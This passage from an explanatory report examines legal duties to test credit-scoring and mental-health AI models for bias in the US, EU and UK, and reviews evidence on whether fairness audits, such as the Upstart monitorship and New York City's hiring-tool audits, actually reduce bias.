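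According to Orrick (2026), another law firm, the changes to Regulation B drew roughly 64,500 comments, with opposition from consumer advocates, state attorneys general and members of Congress, and support from industry commenters and some policy groups. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, observed that many were brief statements from consumers and that many arrived after the deadline. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office to the relevant committees, treats the change as a major rule, the category for regulations with large economic effects.

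### Two lawsuits and no ruling yet

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington in May 2026. Its co-plaintiffs are the non-profit Rise Economy and two companies that help lenders measure discrimination or reduce it in their models, BLDS and SolasAI.

Besides the Act's wording, the plaintiffs rely on its legislative history. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they say Congress deleted draft language that would have pointed to intentional discrimination only, and later twice rejected attempts to narrow the Act in that way. They challenge the rulemaking procedure too, arguing that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments and failed to seek required advice from small businesses. They also say that Russell Vought, the agency's acting director, had no lawful authority to issue the rule.

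The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the amendments took effect on schedule and remain in force. Both sides have since agreed to ask Judge Beryl Howell to decide the case without a trial, and their written arguments will continue into January 2027, Consumer Finance Monitor reports.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts community development association filed the second suit on 29 October 2026, in federal court in Massachusetts. According to Rouzer, they challenge all three changes to Regulation B. Because the two courts are under different appeals courts, they could reach different results, which would make a Supreme Court case more likely.

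The grounds of a ruling will matter as much as who wins. If a court finds only that the CFPB followed a faulty procedure, the agency can start again and issue much the same rule, but a ruling on what the Act means will be harder for any administration to change. Consumer Finance Monitor predicts that the Washington trial court and its appeals court would probably accept disparate-impact claims, as lower courts have before, but that such claims would face "strong headwinds" in the Supreme Court. It suspects that the administration wanted a lawsuit to get the question to the Supreme Court.

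Borrowers can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Act itself without waiting for either case, but they must persuade the judge that the CFPB has misread the Act. The Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency. That ruling equally weakens the CFPB's new reading and any argument that courts should follow the old one because regulators held it for so long.

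### What American lenders still have to do

A lender still may not treat applicants differently because of race, sex or another trait listed in the Act. It must also keep records and tell refused applicants the reasons, because the amendments did not change those parts of Regulation B. However, the CFPB has removed the main incentive in American credit law for lenders to compare groups.

Regulation B also lets a lender keep the results of a voluntary "self-test" from regulators and plaintiffs if it corrects any likely violation the test finds. The lender may even ask applicants their race for the test, despite the usual ban. But the test must produce information that the lender could not get from its loan files, for example by sending people posing as customers to its branches. An ordinary statistical audit of past applications does not qualify, so the protection does little for lenders that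 fear such an audit will be used as evidence against them.

The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, home-equity loans and loans to repair or improve a home, and it still allows disparate-impact claims. The US housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims, but an agency can't repeal the statute. The Act also bans discrimination based on disability, which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not list. That could help a borrower whose mental illness has affected a mortgage decision.

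Whether a borrower has a federal claim can now depend on the kind of loan. If a model overestimates women's risk, as the personal-loan platform's seems to have done, a woman who overpays for a mortgage can argue disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, and the lender may have to justify its model. If the loan is an ordinary personal loan, she must either convince a court that the CFPB is wrong about disparate impact or turn to state law.

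**State law.** According to the National Consumer Law Center, every state except Mississippi has at least one statute on credit discrimination, and those in California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York are especially strong. Not all state statutes cover disparate impact. New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders that the state's law can cover it, and Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. State courts interpret their own states' statutes, so the CFPB's view of the federal Act should carry little weight with them.

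The Massachusetts settlement with Earnest, the student-loan company that used default rates at applicants' colleges, shows how a state can turn a general ban into a duty to test. The attorney general also objected to a rule that automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status, and alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Under the 2025 settlement, Earnest agreed to run fair-lending tests, keep written policies for its AI models and report to the state. The settlement binds only Earnest, but it shows other Massachusetts lenders what the state expects.

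### Guidance that banks may ignore

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks, and its examiners can ask for documents that plaintiffs would not see before a lawsuit. In July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact, as ABA Banking Journal's *OCC removes disparate impact from bank examinations* (2025) reported.

In April 2026 the OCC and two other federal regulators replaced their guidance on the risks of statistical models. The new guidance, described in the OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers how banks should develop, validate and monitor models and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. In the same bulletin, the OCC withdrew its 1997 instructions on examining credit-scoring models, including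 an appendix on compliance.

The April guidance leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions. The OCC published a framework for these in November 2026. Following an executive order, the framework uses the term "Super Intelligence", although this covers everything American law previously called artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) lists credit decisions among the uses its examiners may review, but a footnote refers examiners to the April guidance for ordinary models. A bank would therefore use the April guidance for a conventional formula that predicts default and the November framework for a language model that reads bank statements.

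The OCC's supervisory framework has sixteen components, including data governance, privacy, compliance and testing. Its main principle is that a bank may need stronger controls where a failure would do more harm. A simple program that can move money may deserve more scrutiny than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework creates no enforceable requirements and that its compliance component leaves banks' legal duties unchanged. It also warns that AI can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation.

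Better Markets also said, according to NJTODAY.NEWS, that the framework neglects the principle that a bank's directors and senior managers are responsible for its risks, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate risk category. The first criticism is only partly right. By Morrison Foerster's account, the framework suggests that the board and senior managers name accountable executives and decide how much AI risk to accept, but does not require them to. The second criticism has some basis too, because under the framework's guidance to examiners, a bank also need not set a separate limit for AI risk.

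Examiners can still ask banks difficult questions without an enforceable standard. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were pressing banks about their use of AI. A bank may prefer to have test results ready, but no rule specifies which groups to compare.

### Credit scoring in the European Union

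The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closer to a compulsory test for bias. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The duties for such systems were due to begin in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

From then on, a developer will have to examine a credit model's training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The developer will also have to document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. A lender that uses the model will have to assess its likely effects on people's fundamental rights. Applicants who are refused credit will be able to ask what part the system played in the decision.

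These duties fall short of what advocates of independent audits want. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, and the developer of a credit model checks its own compliance. Most of the duties don't apply to a model put on the market before the deadline until someone significantly changes its design. Lenders update their models often, but the Act leaves room to argue over which updates are significant.

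Regulation 2026/1744 also added Article 4a, which addresses a problem familiar to American auditors. EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data, including ethnicity and health, so a developer may be unable to check whether its model fails an ethnic minority. The article lets developers use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The developer must first show that other data, such as artificial records, would not be good enough. It must then limit who can see the sensitive data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The article does not require developers to use sensitive data this way, and it does not solve the problem of data that nobody collected. Sex and age are not legally classed as sensitive data, so a lender can usually compare men with women without relying on the article.

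EU law already gives applicants strong rights to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The court rejected the argument of SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, that it made no decisions because it only supplied scores to lenders. If the court had agreed, SCHUFA could have left explanations to lenders, who knew too little about the scores to give them.

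In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile-phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to know, in intelligible terms, which personal data the check had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might help. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

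Both rulings help individuals challenge a score, but neither requires SCHUFA or Dun & Bradstreet to check whether its scores are less accurate for one group than for another.

EU equality law forbids unjustified indirect discrimination by race or sex in services offered to the public, including loans. Indirect discrimination closely resembles disparate impact, so a European lender may have to justify a disparity between groups that the CFPB would now ignore. But someone must first discover the disparity, and the law does not require lenders to look for it.

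### How European law classes mental-health software

The AI Act's treatment of a mental-health tool depends largely on whether the tool counts as a medical device, and that depends on what the maker says it is for. Software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment, but not if it only promotes well-being.

Under the EU's medical device rules, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, or in a stricter class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A suicide-risk model would probably be in a stricter class. From class IIa upwards, an outside body must assess the product before the maker can sell it, and AI products that need this assessment are also high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's requirements for these products apply from 2 August 2028, eight months later than those for credit models. The maker must then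 examine its data for bias, as makers of credit models must, but an outside assessor checks the work.

A hospital that builds a model only for its own patients, as GGzE did, can rely on an exemption from the outside assessment. The exemption may also keep the model out of the high-risk class, even though its errors could be as serious as a commercial product's.

Two kinds of tool can be high-risk under the AI Act for other reasons. The first is systems that prioritize emergency patients, which could include one that triages people in a mental-health crisis. The second is systems that infer emotions from a person's face, voice or other bodily data. An app that detects sadness in a user's voice might be covered, but a chatbot that infers it from typed text would not, because text is not bodily data. The duties for both kinds start in December 2027.

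### Health providers and device makers in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health-insurance law of 2010, forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include most hospitals. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which can include a suicide-risk score, a paper questionnaire or a chatbot that helps a clinician choose a treatment.

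From 1 May 2025, the rule required providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. This is the closest American health law comes to a duty to look for bias, but the rule does not prescribe a statistical test. A hospital might comply by asking the supplier for information and training its staff.

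A hospital that searches as required can also miss the most harmful tools. If it looked only for tools that use race as an input, it would have missed the care-management algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but a hospital would need to compare the scores with patients' actual health to notice the problem.

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The rule is therefore a weak basis for challenging a model that sends transgender patients for unnecessary mental-health assessments, as language models tended to do in the Mount Sinai tests. The executive order against disparate impact also applies to the health department, so the department is less likely to enforce the rest of the rule vigorously.

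The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software marketed as diagnosing or treating a mental illness. It assesses whether a product is safe and effective for its stated purpose. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended, but did not require, that makers of AI devices report how well their products work for different groups of patients.

In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical software from FDA regulation as a medical device. A program that only makes recommendations to a clinician is not a device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the reasons for them. A short checklist may qualify, but a suicide-risk score that combines hundreds of variables is less likely to, because the clinician can't check how the model calculated it.

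Congress also excluded general wellness software unrelated to diagnosing or treating an illness. Companies can often choose whether this exclusion applies through how they advertise their products. A company that advertises a chatbot as a treatment for depression needs to satisfy the FDA, but it may not have to if it advertises similar conversations as a way to manage stress. The FDA had not authorised any mental-health devices based on generative AI when its advisers met to discuss them in November 2025.

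Several states now regulate AI in mental health. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with a client. Nevada prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental-health care. California requires operators of companion chatbots, which are designed for ongoing social relationships, to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

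These laws protect users by limiting what a chatbot does or claims to be, but none of the three requires a company to compare the chatbot's answers for different groups. Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots comes closest. It gives suppliers a legal defence if they adopt and follow a written policy that covers, among other things, safety testing and measures to prevent discriminatory treatment of users. The defence is optional, and it is a limited safe harbour of the kind that the National Consumer Law Center opposes in lending.

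### The United Kingdom

British equality law resembles the EU's. The Equality Act 2010 forbids lenders, clinics and app providers from using a practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The Act covers disability, which can include long-term mental illness.

Public bodies, unlike most private companies, have an additional duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. A National Health Service trust that adopted a suicide-risk model without investigating whether it had such biases could face a similar challenge.

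The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, which has applied to products on sale since 2023, requires lenders to monitor the results their customers get and look for groups that do worse than others. Lenders choose the measures and do not have to publish what they find. A 2025 data law also gives people the right to challenge significant automated decisions and have a human review them. As in the EU, mental-health software comes under medical device rules only if the maker intends it for a medical purpose.

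### Mental-health products outside the rules

A company that sells an "emotional support" chatbot directly to the public can avoid nearly all of these duties. Section 1557 does not apply if the company takes no federal health money. If the company makes no medical claim for the chatbot, it will usually fall outside American, EU and British device rules. The Illinois law excludes self-help material that is not presented as therapy, and many states have no comparable law. Since August 2026, the EU has required companies to make clear that such a chatbot is not human, unless that is obvious, but not to show that it serves every group equally well.

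General-purpose chatbots are in much the same position, although people also use them when they are in distress. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to assess large-scale risks to society, but this does not amount to a requirement to check whether a model gives worse advice in Chinese than in English, or responds worse to delusions than to mania. Mood trackers and journals can escape the rules in the same way if their makers claim only to help users understand themselves.

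Consumer-protection and privacy law still apply to these products, and so does equality law in the EU and Britain. Regulators may act against a company that lies about what its chatbot can do.

The same software can be regulated in one setting but not in another. If an American hospital uses a wellness chatbot to help decide which patients need urgent care, Section 1557 covers that use. That protection ends if the hospital stops using the chatbot and its patients download it at home.

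## Whether audits reduce bias

Few laws make companies look for bias, so the evidence on what audits achieve comes from a few cases. Some companies agreed to an audit, some outsiders tested products without permission, and New York City required audits of certain hiring software. An audit reduces bias only if someone then changes the system in a way that helps the people the bias disadvantaged, and many published accounts end before showing whether that happened.

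### What changed at Upstart

The Student Borrower Protection Center published its criticism of Upstart in February 2020, and Democratic senators then wrote to the company about its use of education data. In December, Upstart signed the monitoring agreement with the Center and the Legal Defense Fund. Its most visible change to the model followed public criticism and negotiation but came before any testing began. Upstart had grouped colleges by their students' average entrance-exam scores. According to Relman Colfax, it switched to graduates' average incomes and adjusted the figures so that colleges it classed as minority-serving counted the same, on average, as the rest.

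The auditor then issued four reports:

| Report | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The law, the dispute and the planned tests | Set out the method |
| November 2021 | Proxies for race and national origin; approvals and prices in early 2021 | No close proxies; approval ratio for Black applicants below 0.90 |
| September 2022 | Proxies for sex and age; later approvals; alternative models | No close proxies; ratio for Black applicants still below 0.90; a fairer model that would probably have been workable |
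| March 2024 | Upstart's response | Nearly all recommendations adopted; no agreement on how much accuracy to give up |

The exact ratios are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the gap for Black applicants narrowed between the second and third reports. Hispanic applicants had a favourable ratio in early 2021. Relman Colfax writes that Upstart reported an unfavourable one a year later, though it was still above 0.90. The mix of applicants may have changed, so this doesn't prove that the model got worse.

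Upstart improved its procedures during more than three years of monitoring. It strengthened its testing before each model update and agreed to look for an alternative whenever any group's ratio falls below 0.90. It also developed its own form of adversarial debiasing, the technique Alcarva tried on a European lender's data. Citing the cost, it planned to use this technique to narrow approval gaps only when a ratio falls below 0.80. Relman Colfax did not check how well the technique worked. The final report gives no approval ratios from after the changes, so there is no public evidence that the gap narrowed.

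The parties never agreed on how much accuracy Upstart should give up to adopt a fairer model. Upstart said its own, stricter standard could still reduce gaps substantially, but the auditor did not verify this.

The auditor, Relman Colfax, favoured Model 2, which it estimated would lower investors' yearly return by only 0.45 percentage points, compared with 1.27 points under the more ambitious Model 4. The real loss might have been smaller, because the existing model overestimated defaults on older loans. Upstart instead proposed a separate programme with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, identified by neighbourhood, but the auditor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it.

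Upstart called the approval gap an industry-wide challenge rooted in decades of racial inequity, in a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. That may be right, but nobody can say how much the monitoring changed without a similar, unmonitored lender for comparison. The monitoring may have had its largest effect on other companies, since Relman Colfax knows of some that used the public reports to improve their own testing.

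### When researchers name a biased product

The best evidence for outside audits comes from facial analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament. The software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on any other group, and the researchers named the companies. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, added two companies, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

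| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions and cut their errors sharply, without making the software worse for other groups overall. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, did much worse. This suggests that publicity mattered, but Amazon and Kairos may also have been improving, since there is no earlier figure for either. Both tests used the same photographs, so the named companies could have tuned their software to them.

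Publicity has worked less well where auditors and developers disagree about what counts as an error. Nobody disputes that classifying a woman as a man is a mistake, but when ProPublica criticised COMPAS, Northpointe defended its score with a different measure of fairness. Publicity can also work slowly or fail. The Mount Sinai team published its findings on excessive mental-health referrals in 2025, then tested GPT-5 later that year and found no improvement over GPT-4o.

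Outsiders can test a chatbot the same way, because anyone can send it messages and publish the answers. A lender's model is harder to test this way, because outsiders seldom have access to it. Journalists can sometimes start an investigation without such access. In 2023, Dutch reporters found that the country's student-grant agency disproportionately accused students from migrant families of fraud. The agency stopped using its risk-profiling algorithm, and the government later apologised and set aside €61 million in compensation.

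### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an adverse impact ratio for each sex and race by dividing the group's success rate by that of the most successful group. For tools that give scores, success means scoring above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

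For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 posted audit reports and 13 posted notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule human judgement. The employer decides whether its tool fits that description, and an employer that expects a bad audit result has a reason to decide that it doesn't. Consumer Reports' *New Research* adds that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the audits that do exist.

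Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. The audits did reveal gaps, since 53% contained at least one ratio below four-fifths. But 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which can change the result. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass, a ratio of 0.90, and another 30 applicants did not state their sex. If all 30 were women, the ratio would be 0.69 if none of them passed (45 of 130 women) and 1.15 if all of them did (75 of 130).

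When Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below four-fifths. This extreme case puts everyone with missing data in a single group. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller reviewed the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits. When the staff called the city's hotline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and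 demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

None of these studies shows whether hiring became fairer. The law did not require figures from before it took effect, and employers that posted nothing provide no data for comparison. Tracking over time is also incomplete, because Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 follow-up report for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

### What carries over to banks and clinics

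A compulsory audit of credit or mental-health models would probably fail in some of the same ways. If companies could decide whether the law covered them, many would decide that it didn't. Missing data would be a bigger problem in American lending, where auditors usually have to estimate applicants' race. Requiring companies to publish a ratio also would not oblige anyone to act on it.

Other weaknesses have more to do with hiring. Bank examiners can ask for loan files without waiting for a complaint, and lenders already keep records of applications. Lenders also learn who repaid, so their auditors can check calibration as well as approval rates. Employers rarely have such a clear measure of whether they hired the right people, and they have none for the applicants they rejected.

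Enforcement that depends on complaints would work even worse in a clinic, since few patients know that a model has scored them. New York's ratio would also help little there, because a group that a suicide-risk model flags more often may be at greater risk. A law for clinics would instead have to require a comparison of sensitivity, the share of true cases the model flags in each group, and few clinics have enough cases to do that alone.

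### Choosing the test after seeing the results

An auditor who tries several measures, groups or periods can report whichever looks best. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research that calls this "discrimination-hacking", and their own data show that auditors have room to do it. No ratio can exceed one if an auditor divides each group's success rate by the highest group's rate, but 54% of the New York audits contained a ratio that did. The usual reason was disagreement about which groups to include in the comparison, and there is no proof that anyone was cheating. If three groups have success rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, the third group's ratio is 0.70, but it rises to 0.84 if the auditor leaves out the first group because it is small.

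The choice of period can also affect an audit's result. New York's rules let auditors exclude data from certain periods if they disclose the exclusion, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). A hypothetical lender that approves 60% of one group and 46.8% of another has a true approval ratio of 0.78. With 500 applicants from each group every quarter, it will measure 0.80 or better by chance in about one quarter in three. If it can choose among five quarters, the chance that at least one will pass is over 85%.

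The remedy is to write down the measures, groups, period and cut-offs before anyone sees the data. The evidence for this comes from medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials on heart disease. Researchers began to register their main outcome in advance in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before then, 17 reported a benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things changed over those years, but the drop is so large that flexible reporting probably explains some of the earlier successes.

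### Testing something other than the system in use

Upstart replaced its model while Relman Colfax was still testing the previous one. Some audits in New York had far less connection to the tool in use. The law there lets an auditor use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which a random-number generator had produced the applicants' scores. Random scores will favour no group whatever the hiring tool does, so such an audit reveals nothing about the tool.

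Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same product. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to contain some identical results for HireVue's tools. An employer can therefore post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, even if its passing score differs from those of the other employers. The same could happen with a credit model that many banks buy, since each bank has its own customers and thresholds.

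Auditors need a right of access to the live system, including its version number and settings, and to the operator's records. The permanent record that Alu and colleagues propose would help. In their simulation, an audit based on it detected differences of widely varying size between men and women, but the simulation doesn't show that a real hospital would keep an honest record or act on it.

### Auditors whom the company pays

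Employers or software vendors hire the auditors that New York calls independent. One auditor awarded "pass" marks even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The tools may all have met its standards, or clients may not have published the audits their tools failed.

The strongest evidence that auditors' pay arrangements affect their reports comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran there with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to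 repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

A regulator could assign and pay fairness auditors in the same way, with money from a levy on lenders. The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment would be enough without the repeat measurements. Emissions are also easier to check than fairness. Two honest auditors may choose different measures of fairness, so it is more important to set the measures in advance.

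### Reports that nobody can check

Some New York employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous one, which then disappeared. Gerchick and colleagues had to drop one report from their data because it disappeared before they had saved a proper copy. One company's audit used only invented data, yet its dashboard marked every result green.

A summary can also omit an important qualification. In a press release on the second Upstart report (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2021), the parties said there were no significant price disparities. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) shortened this to no pricing disparities. Relman Colfax had found that Black, Hispanic and female applicants faced somewhat higher rates, but the differences were below its threshold for concern.

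Gerchick and colleagues want a public archive that keeps every audit in a standard format. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items that every report should include. It describes cases in which the published rate supported one conclusion but another figure the auditor had already calculated supported the opposite one. But public reports have limits. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that auditors often can't get the data they need.

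Publication lets others find mistakes, as the comptroller's staff did. It can also change behaviour, though not always as intended. Since 2018, British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish the gap between men's and women's pay. In *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, Emma Duchini, Ştefania Simion and colleagues compared these employers with slightly smaller ones and found that the rule closed about a fifth of the gap, but by slowing the growth of men's pay, not by raising women's. A lender could similarly improve its published ratio by refusing more white applicants.

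### Audits of mental-health products

Kandeel, Abo Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health*, reviewed 35 studies from 2013 to 2024 and counted seven that had checked for bias. The count is only a rough guide, because the reviewers misdescribe some research, including Obermeyer and colleagues' study, which they present as a study of mental-health needs. The count also covers only researchers' checks for bias in their studies, not companies' audits of their products.

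The closest example of a before-and-after comparison is the Department of Veterans Affairs' REACH VET, whose risk factors changed after journalists and senators criticised it. This shows that outside pressure can alter a mental-health model already in use, but not that the new version finds more of the women at risk. Moore and colleagues tested five commercial therapy chatbots, but they compared symptoms rather than demographic groups. A company could repeat such a test, varying the patients' backgrounds, and publish the results for each version of its chatbot.

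### A study that would settle the question

A regulator could find out whether compulsory audits reduce bias by introducing them in stages. It would randomly assign lenders to one of three groups: an independent audit with published results, the same audit with confidential results, or no audit for the first two years. It would collect the same types of data from every lender, starting a year before the first audit. Without the unaudited lenders, a change in the economy or in who applies for loans could look like an effect of the audits.

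The number of lenders would matter more than the number of loans. Suppose that the change in approval ratio over the period has a standard deviation of 0.08 across lenders, and the regulator wants to detect an average improvement of 0.04. By the earlier formula for planning audits, the regulator would need about 63 lenders in each group. This is feasible because the United States has thousands of banks and credit unions. But many of them buy their models from the same few suppliers, and the regulator would have to assign all of a supplier's customers to the same group, so the study would need more lenders.

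Besides approval ratios, the regulator should track each group's approval rate, the prices borrowers pay, and how many of them default. The audits have worked if the ratio rises because lenders approve more Black applicants who then repay, but not if it rises because lenders refuse more white applicants or make loans that people can't afford. The study would also record auditors' fees, staff time, lost profit and how long audits delayed better models. Dividing the total cost by the number of additional good loans would give a figure that both supporters and opponents of audits could use.

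In health care, a trial could audit hospitals in random order until it had covered them all. The main outcomes would be the share of at-risk people the model finds in each group and how many of them get help. If one patient in 200 attempts suicide, detecting a ten-point narrowing of the gap in that share would take about 154,000 patients from each group before the audits and as many again afterwards. Only several large health systems working together could provide that many.

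Most of the AI Act's duties will apply to older credit models only when someone significantly changes them, so EU regulators could get some evidence of the duties' effect without a randomised trial by comparing lenders that come under them early with lenders that come under them later. This evidence would be weaker than a trial's because lenders partly choose when to update their models. Regulators would also need to start collecting approval and repayment data before the duties begin in December 2027.
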